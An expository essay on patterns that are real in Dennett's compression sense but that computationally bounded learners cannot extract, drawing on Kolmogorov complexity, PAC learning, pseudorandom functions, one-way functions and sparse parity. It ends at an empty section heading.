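# Real patterns that computationally bounded learners cannot extract

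## What makes a pattern real, and what it takes to extract one

In everyday speech, a pattern is something an observer notices. In information theory, data contain a pattern when some description of them is shorter than a complete listing. The two senses usually agree, because a person or a statistical program can often spot the regularities that permit a short description. They differ for data that follow a short, exact rule but look random under every practical test. The output of a good cipher is the usual example. Anyone with the secret key can regenerate it in seconds, but there is no known feasible way to tell it from coin tosses without the key.

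Cryptographers deliberately produce data with patterns that computationally bounded learners cannot extract. Learning theorists, who study what an algorithm can work out from examples, use such data to argue that no fast learning procedure can find certain compact rules. A learner here is anything that goes from data to a prediction or a rule, whether a person, a regression or a neural network, and it is computationally bounded if it can perform only a limited number of operations. Every actual learner is bounded in this way, so these data bear on an older philosophical question about what it takes for a pattern to exist.

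### Dennett's criterion

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) asked in what sense beliefs exist. People predict one another well by attributing beliefs and desires, yet neuroscience may never find a separate object in the brain for each belief. Dennett proposed that beliefs are real in the way that patterns are real. To explain this, he started with a simpler example, six small pictures he called frames, each with 900 black and white dots.

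One computer program produced all six frames. It printed ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white to make five black bars, and noise then reversed some of the dots at a rate that Dennett varied. Sending a frame as a bit map, a verbatim listing of the dots, takes one bit per dot, or 900 bits, whatever the picture. A nearly clean frame takes fewer bits to send as the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it. The list of exceptions takes more bits as the noise grows. If noise reverses a quarter of the dots, the most efficient code for the exceptions takes about 730 bits, which saves 170 bits minus those needed to state the rule. If noise reverses half of them, this method saves nothing. That was the case for Dennett's sixth frame, in which the bars had vanished.

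Dennett concluded from this that a pattern is real when some description of the data takes fewer bits than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He called such a description more efficient, meaning only that it is shorter. Computer scientists use "efficient" for speed, usually for a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Dennett also ruled out the shortcut of naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter, because a general system needs a name for every possible 900-dot picture, and those names would themselves run to 900 bits.

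The criterion does not depend on what an observer notices. People easily see the bars in the printed frames because human vision picks up edges. If the same 900 bits were written as hexadecimal digits, a reader would struggle to tell a moderately noisy frame from a random series. Dennett thought that creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that people miss, and that those patterns would have existed all along.

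Dennett's richer example was the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of square cells, each live or dead, and each cell's state at the next tick depends on its eight neighbours. If exactly two are live, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are live, it will be live. Otherwise it will be dead. The rule contains nothing about movement, but a certain arrangement of five live cells, the glider, reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four ticks. On a grid of a thousand cells by a thousand, a full listing takes a million bits per tick. An observer who knows about gliders can instead write "a glider at this position, heading southeast, on an otherwise empty grid", which takes a few dozen bits. The observer can then work out the state of the grid 400 ticks later without any simulation, because the glider will have moved 100 cells. The shorter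 description can fail, since stray live cells in the glider's path may destroy it. Dennett thought so much compression and such easy prediction were worth that risk, and he argued that beliefs are real for the same reason.

If a pattern needs only a short description that exists, it is real whether or not anyone can find it. "Real Patterns" is less settled on this point than the criterion suggests. Dennett warned readers to take seriously the "self-contradictory air" of the phrase "indiscernible pattern", since in the basic case a pattern is a candidate for recognition. He also observed in a footnote that an ordinary computer's "random" numbers come from a small subroutine, so anyone with a brief description of the subroutine can regenerate the whole series. The noise in his own frames was of this kind. On a frame of a million dots, the noise-making program and its starting value would be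 far shorter than the bit map, so a version of the frame that Dennett offered as patternless would contain a real pattern, though not the bars.

### The shortest program

Philosophers, including Suñé and Martínez in *Real patterns and indispensability*, have since amended the criterion but kept the link between patterns and compression. That link rests on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(S) of a string S is the length of the shortest computer program that prints S, with no limit on how long the program runs. Suñé and Martínez illustrate it with two strings of a million binary digits. The first repeats "01" half a million times, so a short program can print it, and K(S) is at most a few hundred bits. The second records a million tosses of a fair coin, and no program that prints it is substantially shorter than one that contains the digits themselves. Dennett relied on the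 definition in Chaitin's *Randomness and Mathematical Proof* (1975), under which a series is random when its shortest program is about as long as the series. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, the size of a translator from one language to another, which matters little for long strings.

Almost all long sequences of coin tosses can't be compressed much, because there are too few short programs. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits, but fewer than 2^999,990 programs shorter than 999,990 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that is more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

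No algorithm computes K(S) for every string S. Finding the shortest program would require running all the shorter candidates to see what they print, but some of them run forever, and no general method identifies which. As a result, failing to find a short description proves very little, although finding one proves that the pattern is there. Chaitin showed that in general nobody can prove that a given number is random.

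Learners therefore use computable substitutes. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, discusses one of them, the total description length, which adds the bits needed to state a model to the bits needed to correct its errors. His example is the string 0110111001101110. Ignoring the overhead of the instruction, "repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits and gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12. "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10. Copying the string out takes 16. The 10-bit description is the shortest of the three, but the string is actually 01101110 written twice, a description that takes 8 bits, makes no errors, and was not among the candidates. Scoring a given description is a separate task from finding the right one, which can be much harder.

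### Data, model and search

A learner can miss a rule for different reasons, and the standard framework for distinguishing them is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys it. The learner receives examples (x, f(x)), where x comes from some fixed probability distribution and f is an unknown rule from a known class. It must produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis that disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. The labels must have some regularity to learn, and Servedio notes that no learner could find a useful predictor if a fresh coin toss decided each label.

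If a rule exists, the learner needs enough data to single it out. A rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs agrees with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). In a class of N rules, the chance that at least one such rule agrees with all m examples is therefore at most N·e^(−εm). This bound falls to δ when m reaches (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε. Because the bound on m depends only on the logarithm of N, even an enormous class can require only modest data. With 2^128 rules, and with ε and δ both at 0.01, about 9,300 examples are enough. If the class instead contains every possible yes-or-no function of 100 bits, ln N is close to 10^30 and no data set will be large enough.

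Other learners have plenty of data but a model that cannot express the rule. Suppose the rule is "exactly one of two switches is on". The model adds up a weight for each switch that is on and outputs yes when the sum exceeds a threshold. It must output no when both switches are off, so the threshold is zero or higher. It must output yes when either switch is on alone, so each weight exceeds the threshold. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds the threshold, and the model wrongly outputs yes when both switches are on. More examples would not help, but a richer model would solve the problem.

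A learner with enough examples still has to compute the rule. The bound on m guarantees that any rule in the class that fits the examples will probably be accurate enough, but it doesn't show how to find one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), discusses a small example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but few can quickly give the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. The difference is that people have a fast method for multiplying but not for factoring. Aaronson suggests that much of what we call knowledge consists of having an algorithm that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. If he is right, someone could have data that completely determine a rule and still not know the rule.

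### Detecting, predicting and recovering

"Extracting" a pattern is also ambiguous. It can mean detecting the pattern, which is telling the data apart from random data better than chance; predicting unseen parts of the data better than chance; or recovering the rule itself.

If 510,000 of a million binary digits are ones, the source is not a fair coin. A fair coin's count would have a standard deviation of 500, so the excess of 10,000 is twenty standard deviations. If the source stays the same, guessing "one" every time will predict new digits with 51% accuracy, without our knowing what produces the excess. In a similar case from Dennett, two people, Jones and Brown, bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones bets on a simple pattern and allows for frequent errors. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones takes for noise, so he errs less often. Both make money, even though Jones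 doesn't know the regularity Brown found.

A learner that recovers a rule and can run it can also predict with it, and a learner that can predict can be used to tell the data from random. A proof in *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) does this by collecting m + 1 labelled examples, training the learner on m of them, and checking its guess for the label of the remaining one. If the labels are coin tosses and the last input is new, the guess is right half the time. If the learner has found any of the pattern, the guess is right more often, and repeating the test enough times reveals the difference. So when no feasible test can tell some data from random, no feasible learner can predict them or recover their rule. The reverse does not follow, because a learner that cannot recover a rule may still predict rather well.

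### A million bits from a 128-bit key

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a cipher that scrambles 128-bit blocks using a secret key of at least 128 bits. If you choose a 128-bit key by tossing a coin 128 times, encrypt the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write the results end to end, you get just over a million bits after 7,813 blocks.

The description of this string is short. Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues (2013), who designed the compact ciphers SIMON and SPECK at the US National Security Agency, compared code sizes on a simple 8-bit microcontroller. With 128-bit keys, AES took 943 bytes, SIMON 732 and SPECK 396. That is about 7,500 bits for AES and 3,200 for SPECK, and the key and a counting loop add a few hundred more. A few thousand bits therefore describe a million, so the pattern is real by Dennett's test. By the same count of programs, fewer than one coin-toss string in 2^990,000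 has a program this short, so luck cannot account for the pattern. The program is also fast. At the speed that Beaulieu and colleagues report for AES, the microcontroller would print the whole string in a little over two seconds.

Suppose someone has the million bits but not the key, and knows everything else, including that the source is AES counting up from zero. She has enough data, because the first 256 bits almost certainly pick out a single key. The expected number of wrong keys that reproduce them is about 2^128 × 2^−256, or 2^−128. Her model can express the rule, because her computer can run AES. Her difficulty is finding the key. *Commerce Secretary Announces New Standard for Global Information Security*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the number of 128-bit keys at about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried 10^18 keys a second would need 3.4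 × 10^20 seconds to try them all. That is about 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe. On average she would succeed halfway through, as NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* points out for an older cipher, but that would still take about 5 × 10^12 years.

She might hope for a faster method than trying every key. Dennett compared the observer of a complicated Life grid to a cryptographer facing new cipher text, with patterns available to anyone lucky or clever enough to hit on the right perspective. No known method comes close to breaking AES, but nobody has proved that none ever will. NIST acknowledged this when it announced the standard, saying that no one can be sure how long any cipher will remain secure. The formal theory of such generators also rests on unproven assumptions. If those assumptions hold for AES, she cannot even detect the pattern, let alone predict the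 next block, with any amount of computing she could obtain.

A running bound limits the computation allowed for using a description one already has, and a search bound limits the computation allowed for finding it. The AES string can be generated within any reasonable running bound, but its short description cannot be found within any realistic search bound. Realistic search bounds rise as hardware improves. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which AES replaced, had 56-bit keys, about 7.2 × 10^16 of them. It served as a US government standard for roughly twenty years before purpose-built machines made exhaustive search practical, and by the late 1990s they could recover a key in a few hours. A long string generated from a DES key in 1977 had the same short description two decades later, when exhaustive search could find it.

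By Dennett's criterion, the AES string and the DES string both contained a real pattern as soon as a program printed them, whether or not anyone could find it. Is that right, or must a criterion for real patterns also state how much computing power the finder may use?

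## Pseudorandom sequences and functions

Whether someone without the key could tell the AES string from coin tosses depends on the unproven assumption that some functions are far harder to reverse than to compute. In the 1980s cryptographers showed that, if this is true, such functions can be used to build generators of random-looking sequences, and those generators to build functions that look random. Learning theorists then used the same constructions to argue that no efficient learner can find certain kinds of short rule.

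### One-way functions

Multiplying two 300-digit primes takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second, but no published method would let today's computers recover the primes from the product within a human lifetime. The definition of a one-way function makes this asymmetry precise. In the standard form that Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, use, a function f is one-way if a program can compute f(x) in polynomial time and every efficient randomised algorithm A satisfies

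Pr[A(f(x)) is an input that f maps to f(x)] ≤ μ(n).

Here x is a random n-bit string and μ is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c.

An inverting algorithm succeeds if it finds any input with the given output. A function that sends every x to 0 hides x perfectly, but it is not one-way, because any guess inverts it. The definition also averages over x. A function that is hard to invert on only a few rare inputs is no use to a cryptographer, who picks keys at random and would almost never pick one of those inputs.

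Any weakly one-way function can be used to build a fully one-way one. Suppose, for example, that every efficient algorithm fails to invert f on at least 1% of inputs. The new function applies f to 2,000 independent inputs and lists the results. An algorithm that inverted each result separately, with a 99% success rate, would get all 2,000 right about twice in a billion attempts. A 1982 theorem of Andrew Yao shows that efficient algorithms also almost always fail when they attack the results jointly.

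Liu and Pass list factoring, discrete logarithms and certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) as the best-known sources of candidates. A large quantum computer could solve the first two efficiently, which is one reason cryptographers have turned to lattices.

### Generators and tests

A pseudorandom generator G is an efficient program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. To judge it, consider a test D, which is any efficient program that reads n bits and outputs 1 or 0. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, define the test's distinguishing advantage as

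Adv(D) = |Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]|,

where s is a random seed and u is a string of n coin tosses. G is pseudorandom if every efficient test has negligible advantage. A source that produces 51% ones fails badly. A test that outputs 1 whenever a million-bit string contains more than 505,000 ones has an advantage of almost 1 against it.

No generator can pass every test if tests can run for unlimited time. A generator that stretches 128 bits to 256 has at most 2^128 outputs among 2^256 possible strings. A test could run the generator on every seed and output 1 only for the strings that the generator produced, which would give the test an advantage of at least 1 − 2^−128. Like the AES string, every output contains a real pattern, hidden only from observers who lack the computing time for the search.

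An older definition of randomness, due to Per Martin-Löf, requires a sequence to pass every test a computer program could carry out, however slowly. No program can print such a sequence. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, describe the cryptographic definition as the same idea with a limit on the observer's computing power. This weaker standard is nearly as good in practice. Their example is quicksort, a sorting method that makes random choices. It can't run noticeably slower with a generator that meets the standard than with coin tosses, because timing it would then be an efficient test that exposed the generator.

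A generator by Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali uses a prime p and a suitable base g. Starting from a seed x, it repeatedly replaces x with the remainder of g^x on division by p, and outputs 1 if the new value is at most (p − 1)/2 and 0 otherwise. With p = 23, g = 5 and seed 1, x takes the values 5, 20, 12, 18, 6, 8, 16, 3, and the output is 10001101. This prime is so small that anyone can list the powers of 5 and run the process backwards. When p has thousands of bits, running it backwards means computing discrete logarithms, and Blum and Micali proved that an efficient method for predicting the bits would give an efficient method for computing the logarithms.

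The construction generalises to any one-way function f that shuffles the n-bit strings, so that each string is the output for exactly one input. The seed is a random n-bit string s and a random string r of the same length. The output is f(s), then r, then the parity of the number of positions where s and r both have a 1. The first two parts are perfectly random. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that predicting the last bit better than chance would allow someone to recover s, which contradicts the assumption that f is one-way. The output is one bit longer than the seed, so keeping one bit of each output and using the rest as the next seed produces a long string. With more work, the same can be done with any one-way function.

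### From a test to a next-bit predictor

A predictor is more specific than a test because it reads the first i − 1 bits of a string and guesses the next one. As with labelled examples, checking a successful predictor's guesses gives a test. If the predictor is right with probability 1/2 + δ, the test has advantage δ.

Yao proved the converse, that any successful test yields a predictor. Suppose D has advantage e on strings of n bits and outputs 1 more often on generated strings than on coin tosses (if not, we can reverse its answers). For each i from 0 to n, let H_i be a string whose first i bits come from the generator and whose remaining bits are coin tosses. So H_0 is all coin tosses and H_n is all generator output. Let p_i be the probability that D outputs 1 on H_i. The n differences p_i − p_(i−1) add up to p_n − p_0 = e, so their average is e/n.

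The predictor picks a position i at random and reads the generator's first i − 1 bits. It fills the remaining positions with coin tosses, the first of which is u, and runs D on the resulting string. If D outputs 1, the predictor guesses u as the generator's next bit. Otherwise it guesses the opposite bit.

When u happens to equal the true next bit, the string is distributed exactly like H_i, and D outputs 1 with probability p_i. Let q be the probability that D outputs 1 when u is wrong. Since u is right half the time, p_(i−1) = (p_i + q)/2, which gives q = 2p_(i−1) − p_i. The predictor is right if u is correct and D outputs 1, or if u is wrong and D outputs 0. The probability of this is

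½·p_i + ½·(1 − q) = ½ + p_i − p_(i−1).

Its average over positions is 1/2 + e/n. Goldberg and colleagues state a slightly looser bound, 1/2 + e/(2n), which serves the same purpose.

Because of the division by n, a test with an advantage of 0.01 on million-bit strings guarantees only a predictor that is right 50.000001% of the time, and confirming such an edge would take more than 10^15 predictions. It still counts as an edge in the theory, because it shrinks no faster than a fixed power of n. The equivalence also implies that if no efficient program can predict a generator's bits from left to right, none can predict them from right to left, because a test can read a string in any order.

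### From a sequence to a function

The length of a pseudorandom sequence is limited by the time available to compute it. A pseudorandom function assigns a random-looking value to each of 2^n inputs and can compute any of these values on demand. A short secret key s fixes the function F_s. An observer can request values at any inputs she chooses, and must decide whether they come from F_s or from a function R whose values are independent coin tosses. F is pseudorandom if, for every efficient observer, the probability that she answers "F_s" differs at most negligibly between the two cases.

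Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Micali showed in the mid-1980s how to build such a function from a generator G that doubles the length of its seed. G_0(s) is the left half of G(s) and G_1(s) is the right half, each as long as s. The construction uses a binary tree with the key s at its root. A node holding a string v has a left child holding G_0(v) and a right child holding G_1(v). The bits of an input x give a path from the root, with 0 meaning left and 1 meaning right, and F_s(x) is the string at the leaf where the path ends. For example, F_s(101) = G_1(G_0(G_1(s))). If the function needs to output only one bit, it can return the first bit of the leaf's string.

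With 128-bit inputs, the tree has 2^128 leaves, too many to write down, but computing any one of them takes only 128 runs of the generator. Storing a truly random function on the same inputs would take at least 2^128 bits.

The proof of security is another hybrid argument, over the levels of the tree. Let H_j be the function that has independent random strings at depth j and computes everything below them in the usual way. H_0 is F_s with a random key, and H_n, with random strings at all the leaves, is a truly random function. An observer who asks about m inputs visits at most m nodes at each level. Changing H_j into H_(j+1) therefore takes at most m replacements of a pair of sibling strings produced by G with a random pair, and changing H_0 into H_n takes at most nm. If the observer can tell F_s from a random function with advantage e, then some replacement accounts for at least e/(nm) of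 it, which gives her a test that distinguishes G's output from random strings with at least that advantage. With 128-bit inputs and a million questions, this guaranteed advantage is smaller than e by a factor of about 1.3 × 10^8.

### Why examples do not help

Valiant noted in his 1984 paper on PAC learning that a general method for efficient learning would break pseudorandom functions. Goldberg and colleagues set out the argument using the procedure described earlier for telling learnable labels from coin tosses. The learner trains on pairs (x, O(x)), where O is either F_s or a random function, and the procedure outputs 1 if the trained learner correctly predicts the label of a fresh input.

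If O is random, the learner's prediction is right half the time unless the fresh input was among its examples. With a million examples of 128 bits, the probability of that is about 3 × 10^−33. If the learner were right 51% of the time on F_s, the procedure would distinguish F_s from a random function with an advantage of 0.01, contradicting the security of F. So no efficient learner predicts a function with a random key noticeably better than chance.

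The same holds if the learner chooses its own inputs, because the procedure passes each request on to O and draws the fresh test input only after the learner has committed to a hypothesis. The proof covers a learner that outputs a key, a neural network or any other efficient program. A learner with unlimited time could succeed by trying every key on the roughly 9,300 examples that the PAC bound requires for 2^128 rules, so a shortage of data is not the obstacle.

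This result holds for keys chosen at random. For any single key, a program with that key written into it predicts F_s perfectly without seeing any examples. The theorem therefore rules out an efficient method that works across the family, but does not show that any particular function is hard to learn. Similarly, the definition of a pseudorandom generator concerns the distribution of its outputs over random seeds, not any one string.

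### Formulas and automata

A polynomial-size circuit can compute a pseudorandom function, so the argument shows that no efficient method learns all such circuits. Michael Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that much simpler rules also cannot be learned efficiently, if certain problems in number theory are hard. One of these is breaking RSA, a public-key cipher. Anyone can encrypt a message x as y = x^e mod N, using the published numbers e and N. Recovering x as y^d mod N requires a secret exponent d.

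Suppose an attacker who wants to read encrypted messages picks random messages, encrypts them herself, and labels each ciphertext with the last bit of its message. She can make as many labelled examples as she wants without knowing the secret key d. If a learner could predict the last bit slightly better than chance, she could use known methods to recover whole messages. The labels follow a short rule, which is the decryption procedure with d written in.

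That rule is still too complicated for a small formula, because raising y to a huge power takes a long series of multiplications, each of which depends on the one before. Kearns and Valiant therefore added the repeated squares y, y^2, y^4, y^8, ..., all mod N, to each example, which the attacker can compute from y. The secret exponent d now only selects which squares to multiply. If d were 13, the rule would multiply y^8, y^4 and y. A Boolean formula of polynomial size can multiply the selected numbers and take the remainder, because the computation can be arranged in few enough layers. An efficient learner for such formulas would therefore break RSA, even if it was right only slightly more than half the time.

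The result extends to finite automata, machines with a limited number of states that read their input once from left to right. Evaluating one of these formulas needs very little memory but may require looking at the input many times. Kearns and Valiant therefore repeated the input polynomially many times within each example, so that an automaton with polynomially many states could use a separate copy for each look. They also covered networks of threshold units with a fixed number of layers, which Goldberg and colleagues describe as a discrete analogue of neural networks.

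These results depend on how the learner gets its data. The examples follow an unusual distribution built from ciphertexts and their powers, and the learner cannot choose them. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can efficiently identify any finite automaton if it can ask how the automaton classifies inputs of its choice and receives a counterexample whenever it proposes a wrong answer. Pseudorandom functions, by contrast, remain hard to learn even when the learner chooses its queries.

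Some fairly rich circuits can be learned. Goldberg and colleagues describe a 2016 algorithm by Marco Carmosino and colleagues that learns circuits of constant depth built from AND, OR, NOT and parity gates. The algorithm can choose the inputs it learns from and is tested on uniformly random ones. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any fixed power of n. It uses a proof that such circuits cannot compute certain functions, because the proof also provides an efficient way to tell the circuits' outputs from random ones. These circuits therefore cannot compute a pseudorandom function that resists attackers with that much time.

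### Ciphers and hash functions in use

The definitions describe families of functions whose keys can grow without limit, but AES has only a few fixed key lengths. For a fixed cipher, cryptographers instead claim that no attack using fewer than a stated number of operations has more than a stated advantage. They model AES as a pseudorandom permutation, which is a pseudorandom function that sends different blocks to different results under any one key.

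The AES string in principle differs detectably from a coin-toss string. Encrypting 0, 1, 2 and so on never produces the same 128-bit block twice, while coin tosses would probably produce a repeat after about 2^64 blocks, or 3 × 10^20 bytes. The million-bit string in the earlier example has 7,813 blocks, so a test that checks for repeats has an advantage of only about 9 × 10^−32.

No theorem derives the security of AES from the hardness of factoring or any other well-studied problem. The evidence for its security is that specialists have attacked the cipher for more than two decades with little success. The best-known attack on full AES with 128-bit keys, published in 2011, takes about 2^126 operations, roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key. This record is not a proof, but it is much stronger evidence than the failure of a few statistical tests to find a pattern.

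Many hash functions have no key. SHA-256, a standard example, turns a message of almost any length into 256 bits that look unrelated to it. Cryptographers believe that it is one-way, but the list of pairs (x, SHA-256(x)) is not pseudorandom, since anyone who suspects the rule can check it by running the program. The rule can be hidden only by keeping part of the input secret. The widely used HMAC construction mixes a secret key into every message, and cryptographers believe that the resulting function is pseudorandom. Such beliefs are sometimes wrong. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same value under SHA-1, an older hash function designed to make such collisions infeasible to find, though no one has a practical way of inverting SHA-1 on random inputs.

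### What is and is not conditional

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that the two differ, but no one has proved it. If they were equal, one-way functions would not exist, which *A Meta-Complexity Characterization of Minimal Quantum Cryptography* (2025) takes as background. In the case of the million-bit AES string again, a "yes" answer to the question "Is there a key beginning with 0 that produces this string?" is easy to check, because the key itself is the evidence. A fast method for answering such questions would reveal the key one bit at a time, in 128 questions. The same procedure would invert any candidate one-way function, and pseudorandom generators and functions cannot exist without one-way functions.

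Even a proof that P differs from NP would not show that hidden patterns of this kind exist. Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds consistent with what is known, and Goldberg and colleagues discuss two that fall between the extremes. In Heuristica, some NP problems have hard instances, but an efficient program solves almost all the instances that come up in practice. In Pessiland, typical instances can be hard, but one-way functions do not exist. People there can generate hard puzzles, but not hard puzzles together with their solutions, as someone does when they choose a key and publish the ciphertext.

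Some hidden patterns can be proved to exist without any unproven assumption, if the rule that generates them may be slow to run. Suppose a collection of programs bets on the next bit of a sequence, each starting with a share of one dollar. At each position, a short rule calculates how much money the programs would hold in total if the next bit were 0 and if it were 1, then writes a bit that does not increase the total. Such a bit always exists because the bets are fair, so the average of the two amounts is what the programs hold now. No program can therefore ever hold more than a dollar, so none predicts the bits with a lasting edge over chance. The rule takes longer to run than the programs do because it has to simulate them.

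Goldberg and colleagues distinguish generators that may use more time than the tests they defeat from cryptographic generators, which must run quickly while resisting tests that take far longer. In terms of the running and search bounds introduced earlier, it is easy to show that some short rules are out of reach of a limited search if the running bound is generous. No one has proved that some of them remain out of reach when the running bound is much tighter than the search bound.

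Leonid Levin constructed a specific function that is one-way if any one-way function exists. It treats the first few bits of its input as a short program and runs that program on the rest. If a one-way function exists, a random n-bit input has about a 1 in n chance of starting with its program, and the output is then hard to invert. Yao's amplification theorem turns Levin's function into a fully one-way function. Cryptographers do not use it because it is impractical and because the construction does not prove that one-way functions exist.

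### How hard it is to measure a pattern

Liu and Pass found that computing K^t(x) is a more natural problem with the same property. K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a fixed polynomial in the length of x. It is a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity, and it is low when x has a pattern that a fast program can use. Unlike K, K^t is computable, because one can run every short program for t steps. But there are exponentially many such programs, and it is not known whether a much faster method exists. In the 1960s, Soviet researchers were discussing this problem as one that might require brute-force search.

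Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average. This only requires that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t(x) wrong for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings x. Few strings can be compressed much, so always answering "n" is close to the truth for nearly all of them. The theorem holds even when answers within a fixed multiple of log n count as correct.

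The hardness of computing K^t gives a one-way function. The function takes a number ℓ and a string of about n bits, runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program prints. Suppose an efficient algorithm could invert this function on nearly all its outputs. Given an n-bit string z, one could run the algorithm on (1, z), (2, z) and so on. The first ℓ for which it finds an input that yields (ℓ, z) is K^t(z), the length of the shortest program that prints z within t steps. The algorithm might fail on rare outputs, but no string is too rare. If K^t(z) = w, some w-bit program prints z, and a random input selects that program with probability at least 1/(n + c) × 2^−w, for some constant c. Because w is at most n + c, this is never much smaller than 2^−n, the probability of z among random n-bit strings. An algorithm that rarely fails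 on the function's outputs therefore rarely fails on random strings, and K^t would be easy to compute for most of them.

The other direction starts from a generator. Its outputs have a small K^t, because the seed and a fixed program describe them, while coin-toss strings almost always have a large one. An algorithm that computed K^t correctly for every string would therefore tell the two apart. But an algorithm that errs on a small fraction of strings might err on all the generator's outputs, if there are few enough of them. For example, the outputs of a generator that stretches an n-bit seed to 2n bits make up at most a fraction 2^−n of all strings of that length. Liu and Pass therefore built a generator that adds only a constant multiple of log n bits to its seed and loses almost none of the seed's randomness. Its outputs make up at least one over some polynomial of all strings of their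 length, so a mostly correct algorithm has to be right about many of them. The generator has these properties only for a fraction of its seeds, but that is enough for the proof.

The existence of fast, short rules that no efficient learner can detect is thus equivalent to a statement about how hard it is to find the length of the shortest fast description. Both are open questions in complexity theory. Later work has found many variations. Rahul Ilango, Hanlin Ren and Rahul Santhanam extended the equivalence from uniformly random strings to strings drawn from any distribution that an efficient program can sample.

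### If there were no one-way functions

Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990 that one-way functions fail to exist exactly when a strong kind of prediction, called extrapolation, is possible. Suppose an efficient program M turns random bits r into a long string, and an observer sees only the beginning. Extrapolating means producing a continuation with the same probabilities as M would, given that beginning. Someone who could invert the function from r to the beginning of M's output would find random bits r′ that make M produce what the observer saw, and could then run M on r′ to get a continuation.

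The r′ should be chosen almost uniformly from the possible inputs, since an arbitrary one might be unusual. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby had shown that this is possible if every efficient function can be inverted at all. The continuation then has nearly the right probabilities. Extrapolation works on typical outputs of the source but can fail on rare ones. It predicts about as well as anyone could who knew M and saw the same data, though it does not find M's own program.

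In 1993 Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst, Kearns and Richard Lipton built a candidate pseudorandom generator from the problem of learning from labelled examples. The generator uses its seed to pick a rule f, by some efficient process, and m random inputs. It outputs the inputs followed by their labels under f, so the output is longer than the seed if m exceeds the number of random bits used to pick f. If pseudorandom generators do not exist, some efficient test must distinguish these labels from coin tosses, and Yao's argument turns the test into a predictor of each label from the previous ones. Together with the impossibility proof for pseudorandom functions, this means that efficient average-case learning of all such rules is possible essentially if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

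Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima strengthened the link in 2026, in a result that Goldberg and colleagues explain. The earlier general method of extrapolation can take time exponential in the difference in length between the shortest fast description of the observed data and the shortest description overall. For a source with an s-bit program, this gap can be of order s. Hirahara and Nanashima break the sequence into blocks and let a description use all completed blocks without adding to its length, so only the beginning of the current block has to be described. The gap is then small on average per block, and the method runs in polynomial time. It works for every source with a short, fast program, but it requires a stronger assumption than the absence of one-way functions, namely that an efficient algorithm can estimate time-bounded complexity for every string.

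The pattern in a sequence can be measured by how far the sequence can be compressed, or by how much a gambler could win by betting on its successive digits, as Jones and Brown did in Dennett's example. With no limits on computation, the rate of compression equals the most favourable betting rate. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) proves that the two differ in polynomial time if one-way functions exist. In that case, some sequences have short descriptions that can be decoded quickly, but no efficient gambler can do as well on them as their compressibility would suggest.

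Quantum computers may allow hidden patterns even without one-way functions. Microcrypt is cryptographers' name for quantum constructions that seem to need weaker assumptions than one-way functions. In one of these, the one-way puzzle, an efficient quantum program produces a puzzle together with its answer, but no efficient quantum algorithm can find an answer from the puzzle alone. Even checking an answer may be infeasible. A preprint, *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026), claims an analogue of Liu and Pass's theorem, that one-way puzzles exist if and only if it is hard on average to measure the time-bounded quantum Kolmogorov complexity of strings that efficient quantum programs produce.

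## Sparse parity and the limits of gradient descent

The arguments about pseudorandom functions cover every efficient learner but rest on the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist. Learning theorists can prove without that assumption that a much simpler kind of rule, the sparse parity, is hard to learn, but only for learners that work with averages over the data. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, nearly fits that description because each step follows an average over many examples.

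In a sparse parity problem, each input is a string of n independent random bits, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The label is the product of the bits in a hidden set S of k positions, so it is −1 if an odd number of those bits are −1 and +1 otherwise.

With n = 1000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of positions, so 78 bits are enough to identify the right one. Writing out a million labels takes a million bits, but a program of a few lines can compute them from the inputs and those 78 bits, so the pattern is real by Dennett's test. Anyone who knows the set can compute a label with nine multiplications. Trying every set would take about four million times as many trials as trying every DES key, though far fewer than trying every AES key.

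### A thousand equations

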